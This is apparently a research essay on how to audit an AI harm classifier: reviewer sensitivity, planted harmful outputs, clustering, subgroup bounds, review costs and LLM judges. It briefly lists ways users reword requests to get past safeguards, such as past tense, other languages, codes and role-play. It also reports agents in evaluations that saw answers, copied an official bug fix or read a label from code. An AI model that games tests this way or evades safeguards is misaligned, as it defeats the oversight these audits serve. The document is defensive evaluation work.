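Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets using data from an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If reviewers had a sensitivity of 27%, the audit in the invented example would need about 111,000 clean reviews instead of 30,000.

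Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in screeners who had just been trained. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

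Their meta-analysis also shows that when targets are rare, people remain about as good at telling them from other things but demand more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is large but may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Harm is much rarer in the invented example, at most about 0.01% of passed outputs if the classifier meets its target.

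Because of this shift, reviewers could be told to report anything doubtful. At an airport, that would cause long queues and many needless bag searches, but in an audit a false alarm only adds one more reading. If reviewers reported 1% of all outputs, the second reader would have 300 to check instead of 30. If the instruction raised the first reader's sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.9, the number of reviews needed would fall from about 42,900 to 33,300. The second reader would have to apply the ordinary standard without becoming too strict.

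It is uncertain how far these results apply to reading AI outputs, partly because audit reviewers usually aren't told whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when observers got this feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that nothing was there, which may teach people to expect nothing. Experiments that give feedback therefore probably overstate the effect for audit reviewers.

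Without feedback, people can also drift in the opposite direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had people judge items one at a time while the kind they were looking for became rarer. Participants began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

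Judging whether an answer is harmful seems closer to judging whether a request is unethical than to finding a tool in a cluttered picture. But a long answer can contain one dangerous step among many harmless ones, and finding that step is more like searching the picture. So reviewers could both overlook buried harm and become too strict about mild cases. Overlooking harm makes a bad classifier more likely to pass the audit, and being too strict makes a good one more likely to fail.

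Suppose the visual-search figures did carry over. Nearly half of the flags are harmful, so reviewers might recognise 93% of the harm among them, as Wolfe's observers did with targets at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the observers found 70% of targets, and harm is much rarer than that among the passed outputs. With rates of 93% and 70%, the 900 confirmed catches would mean about 968 real ones, and 30,000 clean reviews would allow about 142 misses, which would raise the highest miss rate from 10% to 13%. If reviewers recognised only 27% of the harm among the passed outputs, the highest miss rate would be about 28%.

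### What improves detection

Researchers have had little success in reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms, but an audit can tolerate those better than airport security can.

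*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that the low-prevalence effect was much smaller when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than say whether a target was present. But people then pick something from every image. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that the effect returned in a later experiment that asked people to pick the most similar item and then decide whether it was a target. The same could happen in an audit if reviewers picked the most suspicious output in each batch and someone then had to judge those picks.

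Becker and colleagues scattered extra images with known targets through the search and gave feedback on them. Their first experiment added 50 of these probes to 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a target. People found more of the targets in the ordinary images, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

When people searched for both Ts and Os but all the probes contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. A final experiment suggested that probes work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting probes with known answers did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

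Lapses of attention also seem to be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed the rare ones. *Error-prone states in visual search* found that errors tend to follow soon after other errors, especially in tasks without feedback. Shorter sessions might therefore help reviewers, although neither study tested this on text.

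### Measuring sensitivity with planted outputs

Since *s* could be anywhere from nearly 1 to well below 0.5, an operator should measure it during the audit. The most direct way is to plant outputs known to be harmful among the passed ones and count how many the reviewers find. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes X-ray machines that insert artificial threats into images of real luggage and show screeners whether they caught each one. Becker and colleagues report that screeners in the United States must take remedial training if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

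The more outputs the operator plants, the more precisely it can measure *s*. If reviewers find 80 of 100, the best estimate of *s* is 0.80, with an exact 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.87. To bound elusion with 95% confidence, the operator can split the 5% error evenly between *s* and the audit, as when experts review only some of the flags. The numerator is then 3.69, and the lower end of the interval replaces *s*. The table shows how many clean reviews are then needed to bound the miss rate at 10%, assuming exactly 900 catches.

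| Planted | Found | Lowest plausible *s* | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 59% | 62,100 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% | 52,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% | 48,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 96% | 38,200 |

Using 100 planted outputs instead of 25 saves about 10,000 reviews, and using 400 instead of 100 saves another 3,400. About 100 is therefore a reasonable minimum, and more are worthwhile if easy to obtain. Mohl and colleagues also recommend about 100 known positives for measuring a grader's sensitivity. With 400 planted outputs, an uneven split of 1% for *s* and 4% for the audit lowers the requirement from 48,600 reviews to about 43,000.

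Measuring reviewers' miss rate on naturally occurring harmful outputs would be impractical. If 0.01% of passed outputs are harmful, a random sample would need about a million outputs to contain 100 harmful ones, and reviewers would overlook some of those.

The planted outputs have to resemble the harm that the classifier misses. Harmful examples from a labelled test set that the classifier passed are a better choice than the 900 confirmed catches, which may be easier for people to recognise because the classifier caught them all. The planted outputs should also vary in subject and subtlety, because reviewers can have a high average sensitivity and still miss every example of one kind of harm.

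Reviewers also mustn't be able to tell which outputs are planted. If the planted ones have a different format or length, reviewers may spot them without judging the content, and the measured *s* will be too high. Immediate feedback would also reveal them, so the operator should hold feedback until the audit ends.

Adding 100 harmful outputs to 52,000 means that at least one output in about 520 is harmful, which may keep reviewers more alert. The extra alertness doesn't bias the result as long as the planted outputs are spread evenly through the audit, because reviewers are then equally alert when they read the real outputs. But the operator can't apply the same *s* to an earlier audit that had no planted outputs.

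### Borderline outputs and expert disagreement

Planted outputs measure whether reviewers recognise harm that everyone agrees on. But experts may read the same output carefully and still disagree about whether it is harmful, for example when an answer explains in general terms how a poison works without giving a dose.

How much these cases matter depends on how many there are. Mohl and colleagues' graders scored flaws from 0 to 3, where 1 meant "potential" and 2 or 3 meant a clear violation. In one set of 298 records, checked for signs that an AI agent could see the answers to its test, they found 32 clear violations and another 31 potential ones, so including the potential cases would nearly double the count. Mohl and colleagues report that the graders often disagreed reasonably about what qualified. If borderline cases are as common when reviewers judge harm, two careful operators could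 report quite different miss rates for the same classifier.

Reviewer errors matter most in an audit that allows no findings, because a single borderline output can decide the result. After 30,000 reviews, the upper bound on the miss rate is 10% if the second reader dismisses that output, but 15% if the reader confirms it, in which case the classifier fails.

Suppose the classifier passed no clearly harmful outputs but passed 100 borderline ones. A sample of 30,000 would contain three of them on average. If a lenient second reader confirmed 20% of borderline outputs as harmful, the classifier would have a 55% chance of passing the audit. If a strict one confirmed 80%, the same classifier would have a 9% chance.

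The operator can reduce this problem by writing rules for borderline cases before the audit and reporting results under both a narrow and a broad definition of harm. If the sample contains no clear harm and two borderline outputs, the highest miss rate under the narrow definition is 10%. The broad definition has to apply to the flags as well. If 300 of the 1,100 dismissed flags are borderline, the classifier's catches rise from 900 to 1,200, and the highest miss rate is 15%. Applying the broad definition only to the passed outputs would give 19%.

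Dimm also objects to accept-on-zero tests because they are this sensitive to borderline cases. He credits David Lewis with pointing out that reviewers may apply a different standard, or make more mistakes, when nearly everything they read is irrelevant. For the same reason, he warns that combining samples from different parts of a collection can bias the result unless they are mixed before review.

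In the invented example, the operator could shuffle the 2,000 flagged outputs into the 30,000 passed ones and hide the classifier's verdicts. Reviewers would then read 32,000 outputs, about 2.8% of them harmful, instead of one batch that was 45% harmful and another with almost no harm. This adds no reviews, since experts have to read the flagged outputs anyway. Reviewers would also be more likely to have the same sensitivity for both groups, in which case their errors largely cancel in the classifier's miss rate. The operator would still need planted outputs, because the harm that the classifier passed may be harder to recognise than the harm it flagged.

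## Which outputs the bound covers

Even with perfect reviewers, the 3/*n* bound assumes that the auditor drew outputs independently and at random from a defined population. It doesn't apply to outputs that could never enter the sample. If the auditor drew related outputs together, 30,000 reviews may provide only as much evidence as 8,000 independent ones.

### Random selection from a defined population

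Suppose the operator in the invented example doesn't store outputs for users who opted out of logging, and these make up 5% of the passed outputs. After 30,000 clean reviews, at most about 95 of the 948,100 stored outputs are harmful. The audit doesn't bound how many of the other 49,900 are harmful. If 1% of them were, those 499 misses alone would raise the classifier's miss rate to 36%, compared with the reported maximum of 10%.

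Smaller exclusions also remove outputs from the population that the bound covers. Reviewers may skip outputs that are very long or in a language they can't read. The operator can either find reviewers for these outputs or state that the bound doesn't cover them. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a survey of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, took the second approach. It left unsampled areas out of its calculations and stated that the results were valid only for the areas sampled.

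Test prompts can't replace a random sample of passed outputs. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts doesn't limit harm under another unless something links the two. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Textual similarity was about 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.06 between benchmark prompts and the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries.

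Veterinary researchers have long used clean samples to argue that a herd or country is free of a disease. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) list four things to define beforehand: what counts as a case, the population, the period and the rate to rule out. An audit of passed outputs needs the same four definitions. The choice of population can be contentious. Wei and colleagues found that the Digital Services Act doesn't specify whether platforms should measure accuracy on all visible content or only on content that users have reported.

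### When related outputs enter the sample together

If an auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random and reviewers read all ten outputs in each, that makes 30,000 reviews. But a user who gets one harmful answer may well get several, so harmful outputs tend to occur in the same conversations, and a sample can miss many of them at once.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, *r*. When harm is rare, *r* is roughly the chance that another output from the same conversation is harmful, given that one is. If reviewers read *k* outputs per conversation, each harmful output has about (*k* − 1)*r* harmful companions. Counting the output itself gives the design effect:

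1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

With *k* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 30,000 reviews are worth about 8,100 independent ones.

Kaur calls this division a rough approximation for clean samples and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies between conversations and follows a beta distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts (2026)* gives the chance of finding nothing in one conversation under that model as B(*a*, *b* + *k*) / B(*a*, *b*), where B is the beta function, *a* = *e*(1 − *r*)/*r* and *b* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)/*r*. The table applies both methods to 3,000 clean conversations of ten outputs each.

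| Correlation (*r*) | Worth in independent reviews, by design effect | Highest miss rate | Worth by beta-binomial | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15,800 | 17% | 21,000 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 8,100 | 29% | 13,000 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 38% | 8,800 | 27% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 53% | 3,000 | 53% |

The two methods differ because whether an audit is clean depends on how many conversations contain any harm. Under the beta-binomial model with *r* = 0.3, a conversation with any harm contains 2.3 harmful outputs on average, and 30,000/2.3 is about 13,000. The design effect is larger than 2.3 because it averages over harmful outputs, most of which come from the worst conversations. When harm is rare and conversations are equally long, dividing by the design effect never overstates the evidence from a clean audit, so it is the safer choice if the auditor doesn't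 trust the model.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Who Gets Named (2026)*, language models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were as informative as about 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error of a model's test score, which is equivalent to cutting the sample to a ninth of its size.

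The auditor must measure *r* on the verdicts "harmful" and "harmless", because other features of the same outputs can have a different correlation. *The Exceedance Design Effect (2026)* describes 1,000 related rows that were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median score and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

An operator can't estimate the correlation *r* from a clean audit, because it contains no harmful outputs to compare. Anglin (2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*) estimates the correlation from the labelled sample. That works for recall on a test set, but not for a clean audit. An operator could instead estimate *r* by reading the full conversations around the 900 confirmed catches and counting how many other outputs in them are harmful. This assumes that the harmful outputs the classifier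 missed cluster in the same way as those it caught.

### Choosing between outputs, conversations and accounts

An auditor who draws single outputs at random from all 998,000 doesn't need to correct for clustering, even if some harmful outputs come from the same conversation. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to correct depends on how researchers drew the sample, and that similarity within groups doesn't by itself justify a correction. In one of their simulations, the usual correction made a standard error 25 times as large, although the uncorrected one was accurate.

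Sampling individual outputs is more reliable than sampling whole accounts when the misses are concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose all 100 missed outputs came from one account. A random sample of 30,000 outputs would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, the same as if they came from 100 different accounts. Reading every output from a random 3% of accounts would take about as many reviews on average, but it would include the harmful account only 3% of the time.

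Sampling conversations still makes sense when the harm is visible only across several answers, for example when a user collects a dangerous procedure one step at a time. It may also save time if reviewers have to read the whole conversation to understand any one answer. The audit then bounds a different rate, the share of conversations that contain missed harm, and needs no estimate of *r*.

In the invented example, suppose the million outputs came from 100,000 conversations of ten outputs each. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no harm, at most about 100 unflagged conversations contain harm. The operator must also count the classifier's catches by conversation. If the 900 confirmed outputs came from 300 conversations, the classifier could have missed up to 100 of 400 harmful conversations, or 25%. Those 100 conversations could contain from 100 to 1,000 harmful outputs.

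Accounts are the natural unit when the operator wants to know how many people are getting harmful answers. But heavy users produce most of the outputs, and a sample that gives every account an equal chance of selection will contain few heavy users.

Reports that mix units are hard to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. The card reports four prompts, about 1.2% of the total, with a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Those four prompts could have produced anywhere from four to twenty harmful responses out of 1,640. The card doesn't give the rate per response, though responses are what users receive.

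### Bounds for subgroups

A random sample gives each group of outputs roughly its share of the reviews. If 1% of the passed outputs are in Polish, about 300 of the 30,000 reviews will cover Polish outputs. The rule of three also works within subgroups, as Hammad and colleagues note for age and sex groups in drug trials. If those 300 reviews find no harm, they bound elusion in Polish at 1%, which is a hundred times the overall bound.

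The full audit could have missed about 100 harmful outputs, and all of them could be in Polish, where they would make up only 1% of the 9,980 passed outputs. If the classifier caught nine harmful Polish outputs, its miss rate in Polish could be as high as 92%, even though its overall miss rate is at most 10%. To bound the Polish miss rate at 10%, the auditor has to rule out two or more misses among the 9,980. With the small-batch correction, that takes about 7,750 clean reviews in Polish alone. The same arithmetic applies to a product or a category of harmful request with 1% of the traffic.

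Reporting many groups also raises the chance of a wrong bound. With separate 95% bounds for ten groups, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%, as with ten repeated audits. Splitting the 5% error evenly among the ten groups raises the numerator from 3.0 to about 5.3. The bound from 300 clean reviews then rises from 1% to about 1.8%, and keeping it at 1% takes about 530 clean reviews per group. The numerator grows slowly with more groups and is 7.6 for a hundred.

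An operator who will approve the classifier only if all ten samples are clean can keep the ordinary numerator. If any group's elusion exceeds its limit, that group's sample has at most a 5% chance of being clean, so the classifier has at most a 5% chance of approval. An operator who will report a bound for every group, whatever the reviewers find, needs the larger numerator.

Differences between groups can be large. Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments in each community to estimate how many attacks remained, then compared that estimate with the number of removed comments.

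| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% |

The average recall is 30%, but recall in most of the communities is far from that. The spread is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% intervals are 9% to 11% for r/politics and 81% to 86% for r/legaladvice.

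These recalls are upper limits, however. Records of removed comments were incomplete, so Wei and colleagues assumed that every removal was correct and was for a personal attack. They note that moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many off-topic comments. If only a fifth of the removals there were for personal attacks, recall would be about 50%. Both people and software made the removals, so the figures describe each community's moderation as a whole rather than a single classifier.

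### Pooling audits from different months

The bound applies only to the period the sample came from. A new AI model produces different outputs, a new classifier threshold changes which ones pass, and new users make different requests. Each change creates a new population of passed outputs, and applying an earlier bound to it requires an additional assumption.

If an operator reviews 2,500 passed outputs a month and finds no harm all year, the twelve samples together bound elusion at 0.01%, but only for the year as a whole. If elusion was zero until November and rose to 0.05% with a new model in December, the year's average would be about 0.004%, which is within the bound. December's sample would still have a 29% chance of containing no harm. A clean December sample alone bounds that month's elusion only at 0.12%. Applying the pooled bound to December assumes that elusion was no higher that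 month than in the rest of the year.

Researchers who monitor diseases make this assumption explicit by estimating the chance that an infection has returned since the last clean survey. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* analysed 22 years of surveillance of an island population to estimate the probability that less than 1% of the koalas were infected. The probability was 96.5% if the infection had a 1% chance of arriving each year, but 38.9% if it had a 20% chance.

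*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, gives a monthly version of the calculation. For a classifier, *P* is the probability that elusion is below a chosen limit after the latest clean audit. The chance that elusion rises above the limit in the next month is *c*, and the chance that the next audit finds harm if elusion is above the limit is *d*.

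1. Before the next audit, the probability that elusion is above the limit is *q* = 1 − *P*(1 − *c*).
2. If that audit is clean, the new *P* is (1 − *q*) / (1 − *qd*).

As months in which audits find no harm accumulate, *P* approaches a ceiling where the confidence gained from each audit equals the confidence lost over the month. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* describes such a ceiling for polio monitoring in Australia. The table gives the ceiling for an elusion limit of 0.05%, assuming that when elusion is too high, it is exactly 0.05% and stays there until an audit finds harm.

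| Clean reviews each month | Chance of finding harm at the limit (*d*) | Ceiling if *c* = 1% | If *c* = 5% | If *c* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 96% | 81% | 12% |
| 2,500 | 71% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

Earlier audits can therefore reduce the number of reviews needed when *c* is low. *Concepts for risk-based surveillance in the field of veterinary medicine* reports that one programme cut its repeat surveys by 60–80% this way, mainly because few live animals came from countries with a lower disease status. An operator could argue the same way for a month in which the model, classifier and users stayed the same. In the month after the model changes, *c* is hard to estimate and could be large, so the operator should start a new sample.

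### People who adapt to the classifier

The value of *c* is especially uncertain when people try to get past the classifier. Suppose it caught 900 harmful outputs this month and missed 100. Next month the same users make the same 1,000 requests, but they have learned to reword half of the 900 that failed so that the classifier misses the outputs. It now catches 450 and misses 550, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 55% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

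A past miss rate bounds future misses only if people keep making requests in the same way, and the classifier gives some of them a reason to change. Kaur lists several known ways of rewording requests to get past a model's safeguards, including the past tense, other languages, codes and role-play. Once someone publishes a wording that works, many users can adopt it within days. The first month's audit could therefore have been entirely correct and still have given no warning of a later rise in misses.

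The practical answer is to keep sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at the image-sharing site Pinterest for over a year. Each day it draws a random sample of the content people viewed, giving every item a known chance of selection. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area, and the system estimates the share of views that went to violating content.

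The system also records where each sampled item's views came from, so staff can break down one sample by country, part of the site or age of the content. They use larger samples for finer breakdowns. Pinterest measures the share of views because one image can have a million viewers or none. Dobi and colleagues distinguish this measure from the share of users who saw at least one violation, which would require counting by user.

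For alerts, the system averages its estimates over seven days. In three policy areas, the smallest weekly change it can reliably detect is between 5% and 6.5% of the average rate. The formula behind such figures assumes that errors on different days are independent, and Dobi and colleagues treat its result as a best case. In many areas, topic shifts and inconsistent labelling, which a larger sample doesn't remove, cause more daily variation than sampling error does.

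An operator with human reviewers can do the same on a smaller scale. In the invented example, the 30,000 monthly reviews can be spread out at 1,000 a day without adding any. If the miss rate rose to 55%, reviewers would find their first harmful output after about two days on average. One find wouldn't prove a change, because a classifier with a 10% miss rate would also produce about three a month. An alarm triggered by three finds in a week would go off by chance in about 3% of weeks with a 10% miss rate, and would have a 74% chance of catching the rise to 55% within the first week.

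## What the reviews cost and what cheaper evidence can show

Reading 1,000 passed outputs a day would occupy about ten people full time if each output took five minutes. The month's sample of 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, or 7,500 hours at fifteen minutes each. Evidence that takes less reviewer time is therefore attractive, such as results on harmful examples written to test the classifier, or a language model's labels for every passed output. Both can expose a poor classifier with little human review, but using them to show that a classifier is good requires an assumption about the harm that nobody has found.

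### Hours and money

Review time depends heavily on the material. In the Reddit study by Wei and colleagues, the annotator labelled about 600 comments an hour. At that speed, 30,000 reviews would take 50 hours. But the comments were short, and most personal attacks were obvious because they contained an insult or an accusation. Even so, when the annotator and one of the researchers both labelled 100 comments of the same kind, they disagreed on four.

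An AI system's answer can run to a thousand words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed, not counting any checking. Records of AI agents at work can be far longer. Mohl and colleagues note that some test runs use between 100 million and a billion tokens (word fragments) per task, too many for anyone to read in full.

The table gives the labour needed to bound the miss rate at 10% with a clean audit. The review times of five and fifteen minutes and the price of $100 an hour are assumptions.

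| Base rate | Clean reviews | Hours at 6 seconds each | Hours at 5 minutes | Hours at 15 minutes | Cost at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 5 | 250 | 750 | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 7,500 | $250,000 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 500 | 25,000 | 75,000 | $2,500,000 |

A full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year, so the middle row is one to four years of one person's work, and the bottom row is 14 to 42 years. These figures are for the smallest possible audit, which a good classifier often fails. The design that gives a classifier with a 5% miss rate an 80% chance of passing needs about 170,000 reviews at a base rate of about 0.1%, or about 14,000 hours at five minutes per review.

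Faster reading can save money even if reviewers overlook more harm. The number of clean reviews needed is proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is reviewer sensitivity, so the total hours are proportional to the time per review divided by *s*. Reviewers who skim each output for one minute and recognise half of the harm would need 60,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours. Reviewers who take five minutes and recognise 90% would need about 33,300 reviews, or 2,800 hours. Skimming is cheaper in this example, but the operator has to measure *s* on harm as subtle as the harm the classifier passes. If that harm takes five minutes to notice, *s* for a one-minute review could be close to zero.

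### Known harmful examples

An operator who already has a collection of harmful outputs can run the classifier on it and count the misses, with almost no reading. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a classifier with a miss rate of 10% would catch 29 randomly chosen harmful outputs in a row only 4.7% of the time. So if the classifier catches all 29, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 10%.

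At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample contains one harmful output per thousand, so finding 29 harmful outputs takes about 29,000 reviews. This saves little compared with 30,000.

| Target miss rate | Harmful examples needed, all caught | Random reviews to find them at a base rate of 0.1% | Clean reviews of passed outputs for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
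| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 | 60,000 |

The last two columns nearly match for a simple reason. Ruling out a miss rate of *M* takes about 3/*M* harmful examples, and finding each one takes about 1/π random reviews. The product is 3/(π*M*), which is the formula for a clean audit of passed outputs. (The remaining differences arise because 3/*n* is a rough approximation when *n* is small.)

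Most of these reviews would also be part of an audit of passed outputs. In the invented example, all but about 58 of 29,000 outputs drawn from the whole stream would be passed outputs. If the sample contains 29 harmful outputs and the classifier flagged every one, reviewers have found no harm in about 28,900 passed outputs, which is the same result as a zero-finding audit of that size.

The review time goes into finding harm, however the operator arranges the audit. At five minutes a review, finding one harmful example by random sampling takes about 8 hours of work at a base rate of 1%, 83 hours at 0.1% and 833 hours at 0.01%.

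Cheaper sources of real examples are biased. The 900 confirmed catches can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because they include only outputs the classifier caught. User reports of harm cost little to collect, but a user who asked for dangerous instructions and got them has no reason to report it. If the classifier caught all 29 reported outputs, the 10% bound would apply only to the kind of harm that users report.

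A 29-example test that allows no misses is also as hard to pass as a clean audit. A classifier with a 5% miss rate would pass only 23% of the time. Allowing two misses requires 61 examples and raises the chance of passing to 41%. An operator who can get examples cheaply should therefore use several hundred.

### Examples written for the test

Writing harmful examples avoids having to search for them in ordinary traffic. If an expert spends half an hour on each, 29 examples take about 15 hours to write, compared with roughly 2,400 hours to find. But the bound then applies only to harm that resembles the written examples. Suppose 30% of the harm in deployment is of kinds that nobody thought to write. The classifier could miss all of that and 10% of the rest, for a total miss rate of 37%. The operator can't tell from the test whether the share of unanticipated harm is 3%, 30% or 60%.

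Mohl and colleagues used both natural and artificial examples when building AI scanners to find flaws in tests of AI agents. Each scanner was a language model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt describing what to look for in the record of an agent taking a test. The scanners looked for four flaws: the agent could access the answer, a tool it needed didn't work, the answer was easy to guess, or the question left the required answer format unclear. A scanner's task closely resembles a harm classifier's because both involve finding uncommon problems in long texts.

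Human graders reviewed 770 records while the team developed the scanners. Few of these contained clear violations, so the team made synthetic ones. For a coding test, they put the correct solution in the agent's instructions and told it not to reveal this. They removed those instructions from the record before the scanner read it. In other versions, they encouraged the agent to search the web for the exact solution, or told it to announce that it recognised the question and knew the answer.

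The scanners almost always flagged records in which the agent announced its knowledge or carried out a forbidden search, but the researchers considered these cases much less realistic. In the quieter version, agents often ignored the solution and attempted the task honestly, sometimes failing it, so the record rarely showed clearly that they had the answer.

Neither version of the synthetic records would have given a reliable estimate of the scanners' sensitivity. The obvious violations would have made the scanners look almost perfect, while the subtle ones would have made them look worse than they were, because many records labelled as violations showed no sign of one. Mohl and colleagues used the synthetic records only for development and excluded them from every performance figure. An operator who asks a language model to write harmful outputs faces the same two problems, so experts have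 to confirm that each output is harmful, and the collection has to include harm that isn't blatant.

### How well the scanners did on real violations

For the final test, the graders reviewed 742 records. The team wanted about 100 confirmed violations, enough to show that a scanner with an observed sensitivity of 85% has a true sensitivity of at least about 78%. If 10% of records contain a violation, finding 100 by random sampling means reading about 1,000 records. To save time, the team aimed to sample 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each set of tests, which would make violations more common in the sample than in the whole collection. They still found it hard to reach 100, and no single flaw had more than 62 confirmed violations.

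The table gives the estimated sensitivity of each scanner, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Flaw | Confirmed violations | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) | 75% (63–88%) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) | 61% (40–89%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) | 93% (79–100%) |
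| Tool failure | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) | 78% (45–100%) |

The intervals are wide even though people graded hundreds of records, because only the violations count toward the sensitivity estimate. With ten confirmed tool failures, GPT-5.4's sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

The second row also shows that a raw count can be very misleading. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed format violations, or 70%, but its estimated sensitivity is 25%. The graders had checked a much larger share of the flagged records than of the unflagged ones, so the researchers weighted each missed violation they found to represent many more in the records the graders hadn't read. An operator who collected known examples mainly from a classifier's own flags and skipped this weighting would greatly overestimate recall.

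Claude's estimated sensitivity to guessable answers also fell from 98% on the development records to 44% on the test records. The numbers of violations were small (10 and 19), and the team had adjusted the prompts to do well on the development records. Still, an operator who relied on the 98% figure would have expected almost no misses on the test records, where the scanner missed more than half of the violations.

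The true sensitivities may be lower than those in the table. Graders could see the scanners' verdicts while they judged the test records, so they had the least help in finding violations that both scanners had missed. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the human graders may also have missed some violations.

The scanners found real problems, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. In one test, an agent was supposed to run a series of programs and read a label off the resulting plot, but the label was already in the plotting code. In another, an agent found the official bug fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Mohl and colleagues recommend scanners for finding such problems but consider them unlikely to prove that a test has none.

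### A judge that reads every passed output

A language model with a grading prompt, usually called a judge, could screen all 998,000 passed outputs in the invented example. Suppose the classifier missed 100 harmful outputs, and the judge flags 80 of them along with 1% of the harmless outputs. Experts would then review about 10,060 flagged outputs, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each, and find the 80 harmful ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about one harmful output.

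Counting those 80 finds, the classifier missed 80 of the 980 known harmful outputs. Its miss rate is therefore at least 8%, and this lower limit requires no statistical assumption. This makes a judge an efficient way to discover that a classifier is poor.

How many expert reviews a judge saves depends on how often it raises false alarms. Mohl and colleagues' individual scanners wrongly flagged 3% to 16% of the test records without a violation, depending on the model and the flaw. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of the passed outputs, experts would have to read about 30,000 false alarms, as many reviews as in the clean audit the judge was supposed to replace.

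An upper limit on the miss rate is harder to get, because the operator doesn't know that the judge missed 20 harmful outputs. One option is to audit the roughly 988,000 outputs that both the classifier and the judge passed. Showing that the two together miss at most 10% would take about 27,200 reviews that all find no harm, only slightly fewer than the 29,940 needed without the judge. But the chance of getting such a sample would rise from 5% to 58%, because experts have already found most of the missed harm. The upper limit for the classifier alone would be 17%, since it includes the 80 known misses.

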